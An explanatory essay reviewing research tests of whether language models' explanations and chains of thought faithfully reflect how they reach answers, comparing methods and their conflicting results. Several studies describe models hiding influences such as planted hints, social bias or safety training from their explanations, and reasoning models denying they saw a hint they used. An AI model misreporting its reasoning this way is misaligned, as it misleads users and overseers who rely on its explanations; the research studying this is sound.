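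Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what appears to be a real case of separate pathways. Researchers traced some of the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the approximate size of the sum while another computed its last digit, and together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to learn its own method of adding.

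This closely resembles the original worry about T5. The numbers 36 and 59 matter both to the sum and to a description of carrying the 1, so a test that compared which input words were important to each might find good agreement. The researchers also found that Claude's written reasoning did match its internal steps when it calculated the square root of 0.64. But their method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and it may introduce patterns that aren't in the model.

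Eftekharizadeh shows that internal evidence can easily mislead. He added a sentence to multiple-choice questions telling language models that a "domain expert" had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Yet in three of the four models he tested, at most 1.8 per cent of explanations attributed the answer to the expert. The expert's opinion may have had no influence on the other explanations, or it may have influenced them without being mentioned.

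To find out, he looked for a pattern in each model's internal numbers that revealed which option the expert had named, then altered the numbers along that pattern while the model was explaining its answer. In the strongest case, the pattern recovered the expert's choice very accurately (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect), and altering it affected the explanation step more than altering a random pattern did. These results seem to show that the model was using the expert's opinion to write its explanation.

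But Eftekharizadeh also applied the same procedure after scrambling the record of which option the expert had named. The resulting pattern, which should have contained no information about the expert's choice, still produced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. Most of the effect therefore didn't depend on what the expert had said, so evidence of an internal link needs its own controls, just as the 2021 results do. A fourth model passed his control on one measure, though the changes he compared there were of unequal size. He concludes only that this evidence fails to establish that explanations use the expert's opinion, not that they don't use it.

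### Inserting words that change the answer

Stronger evidence against trusting a pass comes from models very similar to the ones that passed in 2021. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, introduced two further tests and ran both on T5-Base models. Their counterfactual test looks for a reason that changes a model's answer but is missing from its explanation:

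1. Take a question and record the model's label.
2. Insert one or more words next to each other in the question, and see whether the label changes.
3. If it does, read the explanation for the new label. If none of the inserted words appear in it, count the explanation as unfaithful.
4. Try several insertions, and flag the question if any of them produces an unfaithful explanation.

One source of insertions is an editor, another T5-Base model trained to fill gaps in a question so that the result fits a given label. It tries four candidates at each of four random positions. The other source is a random baseline that inserts adjectives before nouns and adverbs before verbs, with the same number of positions and candidates.

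In one E-SNLI pair, the premise is about two women having drinks at a bar, and the hypothesis is "Three women are at a bar." The model correctly predicts "contradiction", with the explanation that two women are not three women. After the editor changes the hypothesis to "Three women are together at a bar", the prediction becomes "entailment", with the explanation "Two women are three women." This explanation is absurd but supports the new label, and it doesn't mention "together", the only word that changed.

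Atanasova and colleagues tested four designs. The closest to the 2021 model is MT-Ra, a joint model that predicts a label and writes an explanation conditioned on it. Its results with both kinds of insertion were:

| Dataset | Questions where an insertion changed the label | Share of those where the explanation omitted the inserted words | Flagged questions, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
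| E-SNLI | 63.84% | 48.63% | 31.05% |
| CoS-E | 56.81% | 85.58% | 48.62% |
| ComVE | 58.10% | 73.84% | 42.90% |

(The paper's text gives 37.04 per cent for MT-Ra on E-SNLI, but in its table that figure belongs to a design with separate models.)

The test flagged explanations for 31.05 per cent of questions, but the explanations for the other 68.95 per cent aren't necessarily faithful. For 36.16 per cent of the E-SNLI questions, the search found no insertion that changed the label, so the test couldn't judge an explanation. The flagged explanations are also for edited questions, so the explanations of the original questions may have been faithful.

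The totals depend on how hard one searches. On E-SNLI, the editor alone flags 22.75 per cent of the questions and the random words alone flag 20.42 per cent, but together they flag 31.05 per cent. Atanasova and colleagues note that trying more positions or candidates could raise the figure further. These percentages are best read as the share of questions where a particular search found a problem, not as an estimate of how often the model's explanations are unfaithful.

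The comparison with the 2021 study is close but not exact. Both studies used T5-Base, E-SNLI and the three-choice version of CoS-E, but they trained their models separately and with different settings. The later joint model's label accuracy was almost three points lower on E-SNLI and about two points higher on CoS-E. Neither study ran both sets of tests on the same trained model, so we can't say that one model passed the 2021 tests and failed the counterfactual test. The counterfactual test is also imperfect and can flag a faithful explanation as unfaithful.

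Even so, these results make it hard to find it reassuring that models passed the 2021 tests. Very similar models often changed their answers after a word was inserted, then wrote explanations that didn't mention that word. The 2021 tests weren't designed to find this problem. Labels and explanations can share important words on average even when many individual explanations leave out a word that decided the answer, such as "together".

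The counterfactual test can also miss unfaithful explanations. If "not" is inserted into the hypothesis "The man is resting", the shortcut model changes its label to "contradiction" and explains that sleeping is a way of resting, so it is wrong to say that the man is not resting. The model passes because the inserted word appears in the explanation, even though the explanation still doesn't mention the shortcut that produced the label.

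### Rebuilding the question from the explanation

The other test from Atanasova and colleagues checks whether the reasons in an explanation are sufficient for the model's answer. They turn the explanation into a new input and give it to the same model. If the answer changes, they count the original explanation as unfaithful.

Many explanations in E-SNLI follow a template, such as "X is the same as Y", so they can be turned into new inputs for the model. X becomes the new premise and Y the new hypothesis, provided that each is a sentence with a subject and a verb. In one example, the original premise describes people talking outside a building, and the hypothesis is that they are having a chat before going into the work building. The model answers "neutral" and explains, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." But when the new premise is "People are talking"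 and the new hypothesis is "They are having a chat", the same model answers "entailment". The stated reason doesn't lead the model to its original answer, which may have depended on the part about going into work.

ComVE needs no templates, because the test replaces the sensible sentence of each pair with the explanation. Asked whether a sentence about giraffes with long necks or one about monkeys with long necks goes against common sense, one model correctly picks the monkeys and explains, "Monkeys have short necks." When this explanation replaces the sentence about giraffes, the model picks the explanation instead. Atanasova and colleagues could not find a reliable way to rebuild questions for CoS-E.

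For the joint MT-Ra model, the test flagged 7.8 per cent of all E-SNLI examples and 40.3 per cent of ComVE examples. Much of the difference probably arises because the templates produced a usable input for only 44.87 per cent of the E-SNLI examples. The test flagged about 17 per cent of those.

The paper's text reports "up to 14%" unfaithful explanations for E-SNLI, a figure that Parcalabescu and Frank repeat. It doesn't match the results table, where the four designs range from 7.7 to 9.7 per cent of all examples. Nor does it match the range of about 17 to 24 per cent for examples with a usable input. The table's figures are better to use because they are clearly defined.

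A failure on this test is hard to interpret because a faithful explanation may rely on information in the question without repeating it. The 2021 pipelines had the same problem on CoS-E. A pass is also hard to interpret. If someone rebuilt the example about the sleeping man as "The man is sleeping" and "The man is not resting", the shortcut model would again answer "contradiction" because of the word "not". A model could also pass by giving the same answer to every input. When Parcalabescu and Frank ran the ComVE version on GPT-2, it passed on all 100 examples, although its original answers were apparently guesses. They explain that weak models such as GPT-2 often keep the same answer when the input changes, which makes them look consistent.

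## Other consistency tests and how far their results disagree

The tests from Atanasova and colleagues change a question, ask the model again and compare the answers. Most later tests are similar but make different changes. Some add a hint to the prompt, some rewrite the model's reasoning, and one alters the model's parameters. A changed answer counts against the explanation in some tests, while an unchanged answer does in others. Many test a chain of thought rather than an explanation written after the answer.

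### Hints that an explanation leaves out

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added hints called biasing features to prompts, such as a suggested answer or a set of worked examples in which the answer is always A. If the hint changes the model's answer and the chain of thought doesn't mention it, the explanation fails.

Parcalabescu and Frank illustrate this with an imagined model that is asked whether 3! (1 × 2 × 3) equals 3 or 6. Without a hint, the model works out the product and correctly answers 6. When the user suggests 3, it writes "3! = 3" and answers 3. A faithful explanation would have to include something like "because you suggested it".

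Failures of this kind are easy to understand because the tester knows that the hint changed the answer. But *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A pass reveals little about explanations if the model ignored the hint, because there was no influence to report.

The problem also occurs in reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier work in which such models denied noticing a hint, saying, for example, "I don't see any hints in this question", while demonstrably using it in their answers. This is worse than not mentioning the hint, because a reader who checks the reasoning for outside influence finds an explicit assurance that there was none. These documented cases don't show how often this happens.

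### Changing the written reasoning

A chain of thought comes before the answer, but the answer may not depend on it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for such a dependence by changing the reasoning in four ways:

- **Early answering:** They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the model already gives its final answer at that point, the remaining sentences made no difference.
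- **Adding mistakes:** Another model rewrote one sentence to contain an error, and the original model continued from there. If the answer stays the same, the model may be ignoring its reasoning.
- **Filler tokens:** They replaced the whole chain with rows of dots. If the dots improve accuracy, the model may be benefiting from extra computation that its written reasoning doesn't reveal.
- **Paraphrasing:** Another model reworded the beginning of the reasoning without seeing the question. If accuracy falls, the exact wording may carry information that a human reader would miss.

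In one question, 30 per cent of an imaginary people own a television, and 24 per cent of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied these to get 7.2 per cent. When the inserted mistake changed 24 to 20, the model calculated 6 per cent, which wasn't one of the choices, and picked 4.67. (Lanham and colleagues describe this as picking the closest choice, although 7.2 is slightly closer to 6.) The model's answer clearly depended on the written reasoning.

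They tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. To summarise the first two tests, they plotted how often the model gave its original answer against how much of the original reasoning remained, and measured the area above the curve. A larger area means that the answers depended more on the reasoning. These are five of the eight sets:

| Questions | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
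|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time on AQuA, but less than 10 per cent of the time on ARC Easy and two other sets of science questions. Dots in place of reasoning didn't improve accuracy, and paraphrasing the reasoning hardly affected it, so Lanham and colleagues found no sign that the benefit of reasoning came from hidden computation or from information hidden in its wording.

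The answers depended on the reasoning much more on LogiQA than on most other datasets. But the reasoning barely improved accuracy there, so a model can evidently follow its reasoning without becoming much more accurate.

Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful even if it affects the answer, and faithful even if the model had settled on the answer beforehand. On ARC Easy, the model was right 96 per cent of the time without writing any reasoning. Its reasoning could still describe how it reaches those answers, even though removing the text wouldn't change them.

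### Erasing a reasoning step from the model

Deleting a sentence from a chain of thought doesn't delete what the model knows. If the sentence said that wind fills a boat's sails, the model may still rely on that fact when it answers. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore tried to remove the content of each sentence from the model's parameters:

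1. Get the model's answer with and without a chain of thought, and keep only questions where the two agree.
2. Split the chain of thought into sentences.
3. For one sentence, train the model to make its content words less likely. This is called unlearning.
4. Ask the altered model for an answer, without a chain of thought.
5. Go back to the original model and do the same for the next sentence. If unlearning any sentence changes the answer, count the chain of thought as faithful.

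This reverses the usual logic of a one-sided test. A changed answer counts as evidence for faithfulness, but an unchanged one is inconclusive, because the unlearning may have failed or the model may be able to reach the same answer another way. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their result as a lower bound on how often a model's reasoning is faithful.

They compared it with a version of the added-mistakes test on four models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters. These are the percentages of chains of thought that each test counted as faithful on two of the four datasets:

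| Model | ARC-Challenge, unlearning | ARC-Challenge, added mistakes | StrategyQA, unlearning | StrategyQA, added mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 39.58 | 16.15 | 30.65 | 32.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.41 | 31.07 | 71.02 | 48.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 40.00 | 31.58 | 48.19 | 30.21 |
| Phi-3 mini | 39.05 | 27.62 | 22.22 | 49.74 |

Across all four datasets, unlearning gave a higher score than added mistakes in 12 of 16 comparisons. On StrategyQA, Phi-3 has the lowest score of the four models by unlearning and the highest by added mistakes. Unlearning may have worked badly in that case, since it reduced the probability of the target sentences by only 18.7 per cent, the smallest reduction in the study.

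I am also cautious about the lower bound because unlearning can change answers by accident. Tutek and colleagues checked this on 20 other questions from the same dataset. For LLaMA 3 8B on StrategyQA, 95.7 per cent of those answers stayed the same after a sentence was unlearned. But a chain of thought counts as faithful if unlearning any one of its sentences changes the answer, so each sentence adds another chance of an accidental pass. With five sentences and independent accidents, about 20 per cent of chains would pass by accident (1 − 0.957⁵), compared with the 30.65 per cent that did pass. That estimate is probably too high, since some of the other questions may have needed the fact that the model had just unlearned. Still, the true share of faithful chains could be below the supposed lower bound.

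Even a genuine change in the answer shows only that the model depended on the information in the sentence, not that it used the information in the way the sentence describes. Human ratings of how well each sentence supported the answer correlated only weakly (0.15) with the effect of unlearning that sentence.

### Measuring small influences

The counterfactual test from Atanasova and colleagues inserts a word and examines the explanation only if the label changes. Siegel, Heess and colleagues point out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) that the test therefore treats an insertion as relevant if it raises a label's probability from 49 to 51 per cent, but not if the rise is from 1 to 49. They also note that a model could get a perfect result by repeating the whole question as its explanation, because the explanation would always include the inserted word.

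Their alternative measures how much an insertion shifts the probabilities of all the labels, using the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of label x before and after the insertion. Suppose an inserted word changes the probabilities of "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2, although the answer is still "have fun".

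The final score is the correlation, over many insertions, between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. It is positive if explanations mention influential words more often than unimportant ones. A model can no longer raise its score by repeating the whole question in its explanations, because they would then mention every inserted word, whether influential or not.

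For Llama 2 70B, answering before explaining, the two ways of scoring gave these results:

| Dataset | Unfaithful by the original test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| E-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA scores best on the original test and worst on the correlation. Its explanations are long and repeat much of the question, so they usually include an inserted word whether or not it mattered. The model, questions and insertions are the same in both columns, so the disagreement comes entirely from the scoring. Siegel and colleagues admit that the correlation is limited too, because it checks whether a word appears, not whether the explanation makes sense.

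Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, apply a similar idea to whole concepts, such as a person's gender or wealth. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job, and picked the woman in 74 per cent of 100 trials. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it still picked the woman 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations mentioned age, skills and personality, but never gender.

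To find such cases systematically, they use GPT-4o to list the concepts in a question and to rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. A concept's measured influence is the average shift in the model's answer probabilities across the rewritten versions, calculated as a Kullback–Leibler divergence (another measure of distance between sets of probabilities). Its claimed influence is how often the model's explanations indicate, explicitly or implicitly, that it mattered. The faithfulness score is the correlation between measured and claimed influence.

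One of their questions comes from the social-bias part of Turpin and colleagues' study. A rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, the rich man double-checks the oven, and the question is who is "generally incompetent". For the two GPT models, the results were:

| Concept | GPT-3.5, measured | GPT-3.5, claimed | GPT-4o, measured | GPT-4o, claimed |
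|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| **Faithfulness score** | **0.72** | | **−0.34** | |

Both models nearly always answered "undetermined" and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. But when the question left out the men's wealth, both often chose the man who asked for help. So the mention of wealth had helped keep them from choosing, probably because of safety training, but their explanations omitted this influence.

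GPT-3.5's explanations almost never mention wealth, which strongly influenced its answers, yet it scored 0.72 because, with three concepts, getting the other two right is enough for a high correlation. Over the 30 social-bias questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but the 90 per cent intervals overlap widely (GPT-3.5's runs from 0.42 to 1.00), so the order is uncertain. Matton and colleagues add that GPT-3.5's explanations more often hid social bias, while GPT-4o's more often hid the effect of safety measures. A user might well consider hidden social bias worse, whatever the scores.

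On 30 medical exam questions, the scores were lower, between 0.30 and 0.50. In one case about a young woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, her mental state on arrival influenced Claude's answers most, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it and always mentioned her vital signs, which mattered much less.

### Running the tests on the same models

Researchers had mostly run these tests on different models and questions, so their results were hard to compare. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore built the Comparative Consistency Bank, which applies existing tests to the 11 models and five tasks they used for CC-SHAP. It includes the two tests from Atanasova and colleagues, the biasing features test, and the four changes to a chain of thought, but neither of the 2021 tests.

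Here are the percentages of 100 E-SNLI examples that each test judged faithful, for five of the models:

| Test | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 2 7B chat | Mistral 7B chat | Falcon 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edits | 65 | 52 | 60 | 12 | 58 |
| Biasing features | 1 | 38 | 47 | 1 | 100 |
| Early answering | 53 | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| Filler tokens | 57 | 27 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Adding mistakes | 58 | 18 | 26 | 5 | 0 |
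| Paraphrasing | 47 | 71 | 59 | 99 | 100 |

The measured faithfulness of LLaMA 2 7B ranges from 1 to 65 per cent of cases, depending on the test. The model also did no better at the task than guessing, which would get about 33 per cent of the labels right. It got 23 per cent right when it answered directly and 32 per cent with a chain of thought. If the model was guessing, it's hard to say what a faithful explanation of its answers would look like.

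GPT-2's column is easier to explain, because five of its results reflect its tendency to keep its answer when the input changes, as it did on the rebuilt ComVE questions. A model that never changes its answer passes the biasing-features and paraphrasing tests, because neither the hint nor the new wording has any effect. It fails the early answering, filler tokens and added mistakes tests because they require the answer to change.

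The same opposition appears across all 11 models. From the published table, I calculated a correlation of about −0.9 between the early-answering and paraphrasing scores on E-SNLI. A model whose answers depend heavily on its reasoning tends to do well on early answering and badly on paraphrasing. Lanham and colleagues did not intend this conflict. They used paraphrasing to see whether average accuracy fell, and accuracy can hold steady even if many individual answers change. The bank instead scores paraphrasing as pass or fail for each example, so any change in the answer is penalised, including one caused by randomness in the writing.

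Averaging the test results would hide these differences. Over the five chain-of-thought tests, LLaMA 2 7B averages 43 per cent and GPT-2 averages 40 per cent, although the two models behave very differently. Parcalabescu and Frank publish a combined ranking, with LLaMA 2 7B and LLaMA 2 13B chat at the top and Falcon 7B at the bottom, but they advise caution in reading it because the tests are so different.

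### Whether larger models are more faithful

The tests also give conflicting results on whether explanations become more faithful as models grow. Lanham and colleagues found that they mostly become less faithful. On seven of their eight sets of questions, a chain of thought changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, larger models also relied less on written reasoning, and all models relied on it less when the sums were easier.

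Siegel and colleagues found roughly the opposite. Llama 2 70B had higher correlations on E-SNLI and ComVE than the 7B and 13B versions. Parcalabescu and Frank found no clear trend in their bank of consistency tests, and the intervals in Matton and colleagues' study are too wide to show one.

These findings don't necessarily contradict each other, because the two papers use "faithfulness" for different things. Lanham and colleagues measured how much a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. A more capable model depends on it less because it can answer more questions without writing anything down. Siegel and colleagues measured how good a model is at mentioning the words that influenced it, and the same model might be better at this. Someone who reads only the conclusions could pick a small model based on one paper and a large model based on the other.

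### Testing a reason for rejecting a candidate

Rastogi (September 2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tests a more specific kind of claim. When a language model chooses among several candidates, its stated reason for rejecting one is often that the candidate's description lacks some fact. Rastogi adds the missing fact and asks the model again.

In one example, Llama 3.1 8B is asked which of two films had the director who died later, and is given short profiles of six candidates. It picks one film, and its explanation for ruling out *The Hole in the Wall* is that the profile doesn't mention the director's death. Rastogi then adds a false sentence to that profile saying that the director died in 2010, which supplies the missing information. The model now picks *The Hole in the Wall* and cites the new sentence.

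This could happen because the fact mattered, or because any new sentence draws attention to a profile. Rastogi therefore uses four edits and compares how often each one moves the choice to the edited candidate:

| | Added to the rejected candidate | Added to a candidate the model didn't mention |
|---|---|---|
| **The missing fact** | Tests the stated reason | Tests whether the fact helps any candidate |
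| **An irrelevant sentence of similar length** | Tests whether any edit has an effect | The same, in another place |

Rastogi ran this test on six open models in three experiments. One of the models is a smaller reasoning model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. In the first experiment, with four candidates and about 380 usable questions, the missing fact moved the choice to the rejected candidate in 25 cases where the irrelevant sentence didn't, and the opposite happened in 7. The difference held up after he corrected for twelve comparisons, and also when he left out any one of the three models. The effect is fairly small, a net change in 18 of about 380 choices.

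The other results are mixed. The same comparison wasn't significant with six candidates, or in the experiment with three other models, including the reasoning model. That experiment was too small to distinguish no effect from a weak one. The strongest result didn't involve the stated reason. With six candidates, the irrelevant sentence moved the choice to the edited candidate much more often if the model had rejected that candidate than if it hadn't mentioned it. The rejected candidate is usually the model's second choice, so a small change may be enough to make the model choose it.

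Rastogi also measured the effects through the probabilities the model gave to each candidate's letter. These agreed with the written choices on whether the missing fact helped, but gave the opposite result in four of six comparisons on whether the edit's location mattered. He tried three explanations for this disagreement and found support for none. The probability method didn't work on the reasoning model because it always begins its reply with a block of reasoning rather than a letter.

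He cautions that if adding the fact changes the choice, this shows only that the model is sensitive to the fact now. It may still have rejected the candidate for some other reason the first time. For about 32 per cent of the specific reasons, the fact described as missing was actually in the profile, so reading the profile is enough to catch these errors.

### What the disagreements can mean

When two tests give different results, they may be measuring different things. A model's chain of thought could always include the fact that a hint influenced the answer, even if the model would reach the same answer without a chain of thought. Such a model would pass the biasing-features test and fail the early-answering test, and both results would be correct.

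They may also be testing different kinds of explanation. In the bank, the 65 per cent for LLaMA 2 7B on counterfactual edits is for explanations written after an answer, while the 1 per cent on biasing features is for chains of thought. A model might be reliable in only one of these situations. Siegel and colleagues draw a similar distinction between two kinds of faithfulness. Any explanation can have explanatory faithfulness, which means that it reflects how the model decides. Causal faithfulness also requires the answer to depend on the written reasoning, which is possible only if the reasoning comes first. Tests that remove or corrupt a chain of thought check for this dependence, so they can't be used on the explanations that T5 wrote in 2021.

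Neither of these reasons covers every case. On ECQA, the original counterfactual test and the correlation gave opposite impressions of the same explanations because the original test wrongly rewarded repetition. Software errors can matter as much. Rastogi found that his program for reading the models' choices sometimes recorded a candidate the model had just rejected as its choice. This affected 17.1 per cent of the responses he could check. With the error left in, he would have reported six significant results instead of four.

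The choice of test therefore affects how the results are used. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* used two faithfulness measures to select a model's own explanations as examples for later prompts. Because the measures disagreed substantially, the selected explanations differed, which changed how much the examples helped. Sun concludes that no single measure is enough for all tasks and applications.

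We can't tell which measure to believe just by using several. Parcalabescu and Frank's bank had no examples whose faithfulness they knew in advance, so they couldn't check which of the conflicting figures were right.

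## What a failure shows and how to use a growing set of tests

Passing these tests is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. Failing one proves that the explanation is unfaithful only if every faithful explanation has the property being tested. If some faithful explanations lack it, a failure is only evidence against faithfulness, and the more common those exceptions are, the weaker that evidence is.

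### Three assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg looked at how researchers had evaluated faithfulness and found that the methods depended on three assumptions. They set these out without endorsing them, and left it to later work to discuss whether they hold:

- The model assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. An explanation method is then unfaithful if it explains two such models differently, or if following the explanation leads to a different decision from the model's.
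- The prediction assumption: on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method is then unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs.
- The linearity assumption: some parts of the input matter more to the reasoning than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest. Without something like this, a list of importance scores couldn't be a faithful explanation.

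Wiegreffe and colleagues don't discuss which of these assumptions their tests need, but robustness equivalence relies mainly on the prediction assumption. If a little noise doesn't change the answer "have fun", the reasoning should be much the same, and so should the explanation. If the noise changes the answer, the reasoning must have changed, and the explanation should change too.

Jacovi and Goldberg thought robustness measures would be difficult to apply to language, because words can't change by a tiny amount. The 2021 test avoids this problem by adding noise to the embeddings. But the assumption covers only similar inputs, and it's doubtful that the noisy input is still similar to the original at the noise levels where T5 starts to produce gibberish.

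Feature-importance agreement relies on the linearity assumption, because it gives each input token one score for the label and one for the explanation. Suppose the premise is that a man is sleeping and the hypothesis is "The man is not awake." "Awake" on its own would suggest a contradiction, and only "not awake" gives entailment. Separate scores for "not" and "awake" can't represent this.

Both tests also partly rely on the model assumption. Remove and retrain (ROAR) uses the accuracy of a new model as evidence about which words the original model used. For the rationale quality score, an observer predicts an answer with the help of an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg list a similar procedure with human observers under the model assumption.

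Taken literally, the model assumption is false, because two systems could add by different methods and still agree on every sum. For example, the school method of carrying the 1 gives 95 for 36 + 59, and so does the method Anthropic traced in Claude, which uses two parallel paths.

The prediction assumption has exceptions too. Suppose a model normally chooses "have fun" because it is the only choice that fits grammatically after "trying to", and noise then makes "trying to" unreadable. The model might give the same answer because it associates friends with fun. A faithful explanation would then cite that association instead of grammar, even though the answer stayed the same. Someone who compared the content of the two explanations would record a failure.

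### How a faithful explanation could fail the 2021 tests

In the noise test, a label may simply be harder to change than a sentence. Suppose a model scores "have fun" 6 points higher than the next-best answer, but scores each word of a 15-word explanation only 2 points higher than the next-best word. Noise then changes each gap by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points.

The label will change only if the noise shifts its gap by three standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens about once in 740 tries. Each word of the explanation will change after a shift of only one standard deviation, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. If these changes are independent, all 15 words stay the same only about 7 per cent of the time. Some of the new words might be harmless synonyms, but a wrong word early in the sentence can also make the rest of it wrong. The noise would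 probably ruin the explanation long before it changed the label, even if the explanation originally described the model's choice perfectly.

The label can also be more fragile than the explanation. In the example of the woman standing behind a child in a swing, if the model can hardly decide between "neutral" and "entailment", slight noise could change the label, while the explanation that she may or may not be the mother remains a fair account of the choice.

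Feature-importance agreement can fail because an explanation needs words that the answer doesn't. In the question about balloons, Joan has 9, Sally has 5 and Jessica has 2. The total depends on the three numbers and would be the same if the children had other names. But a natural explanation would be that Joan's 9, Sally's 5 and Jessica's 2 make 16, and a model can't write this without the names.

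Suppose each number contributes one third to the answer, while the three numbers and three names each contribute one sixth to the explanation. The CC-SHAP score is

(3 × ⅓ × ⅙) / (√⅓ × √⅙) ≈ 0.71

This explanation is entirely faithful. The invented shortcut model, which answered "contradiction" whenever the input contained "not" and then explained its answer in terms of sleeping and resting, scored 0.80. A threshold of 0.75 would reject the faithful explanation and accept the unfaithful one.

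The 2021 test is easier to pass here because Wiegreffe and colleagues accept an effect in either direction. Hiding the children's names wouldn't make the total harder to calculate, but hiding the numbers would damage both outputs. Their rule makes a pass less informative but prevents some false alarms.

### False alarms in the later tests

The counterfactual test from Atanasova and colleagues inserts a word that changes the label, then checks whether the explanation mentions it. In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model predicts "neutral" because not all men are tall. After the test changes the hypothesis to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model predicts "contradiction" and explains, "A man is not a tall person", without mentioning "blue".

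The explanation fails because it doesn't mention "blue". Most likely the model detected that the suits have different colours, and the explanation left this out. But the extra word may instead have changed how the model treated "tall", in which case the explanation would be accurate, even though it seems silly.

Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that an inserted word could make a model rely on other parts of the input. They suspect this is rare, especially when the tester adds words instead of deleting them, but they leave the question to future work. They also argue that an explanation should still point to the inserted word, because inserting it changed the prediction.

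That demand is unfair because the model is asked to explain one answer, not why its answer changed. Its input is only the edited question, which doesn't indicate that "blue" is new, and the most important reason for its answer might be a word that was also in the original question.

A false alarm could also occur when an explanation refers to the inserted word by a synonym. One of the researchers read 100 explanations for each model, 800 in total, and found no such case.

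If a tester adds a hint to a prompt and it has no effect on the model, the model has no influence to report. *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* therefore examines cases where the hint changed the answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor thought the answer was D. When DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, switched to the suggested answer, it described the hint's influence 59 per cent of the time.

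Even a switch doesn't prove the hint caused it, because many models answer differently from one run to the next. Suppose 12 answers out of 100 switch to D after the hint, but 3 of those would have switched to D on a second run without it. A quarter of the switches have nothing to do with the hint, and a faithful explanation for those answers wouldn't mention it. Testers can estimate how many answers would switch anyway by repeating the questions without the hint.

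Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, count an unmentioned insertion as a failure only if it changed the answer:

| | Explanation mentions the insertion | Explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| **Insertion changed the answer** | Correct | Failure |
| **Insertion didn't change the answer** | Failure | Correct |

The lower left case can also be a false alarm. An inserted word might raise the probability of the model's existing answer from 70 to 95 per cent. Because the answer stays the same, the test treats the word as having no influence and fails a faithful explanation that mentions it.

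A model can fail a test that cuts or corrupts its chain of thought because its answer didn't need the written reasoning, which may still be faithful. Lanham and colleagues look for such post-hoc reasoning, written after the model's conclusion is fixed, because reasoning that isn't post-hoc has fewer ways to be unfaithful.

In their test with added mistakes, an unchanged answer is suspicious only if the edited sentence contains an error. They estimate that their method produced a plausible mistake at least 80 per cent of the time, so up to a fifth of the edits may have given no good reason for the answer to change. In other cases, the model might have detected the mistake and not used it in its answer.

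### Acting on failures but not on passes

Lanham and colleagues give the clearest account of how such tests should work together, in an approach they call "defense-in-depth". They use each test to rule out one class of unfaithfulness, and don't intend any one test as conclusive evidence that reasoning is faithful.

Their tests cover post-hoc reasoning, hidden computation and information hidden in the wording. A footnote adds a fourth possibility, that careful-sounding reasoning improves answers only because it leads the model to imitate a more careful writer. They didn't test this because earlier researchers had found evidence against it. They admit that their list may be incomplete and that, without known cases of faithful reasoning, it is unclear how much weight each experiment deserves.

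Neither they nor Wiegreffe and colleagues set out a full procedure for acting on the results, but one that fits their approach would have three rules:

1. If an explanation or a model fails, reject it for the intended use or investigate the failure.
2. If it passes, do nothing. The pass is not a reason to start relying on its explanations.
3. When someone finds a new kind of unfaithfulness, build a test for it and run it on every model, including those that passed the earlier tests.

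The set of tests would grow from examples like "The man is not awake", the hypothesis that exposes the invented shortcut model. Researchers could turn it into a test by writing many hypotheses in which "not" belongs to a true statement, then run that test on all the other models that had passed so far.

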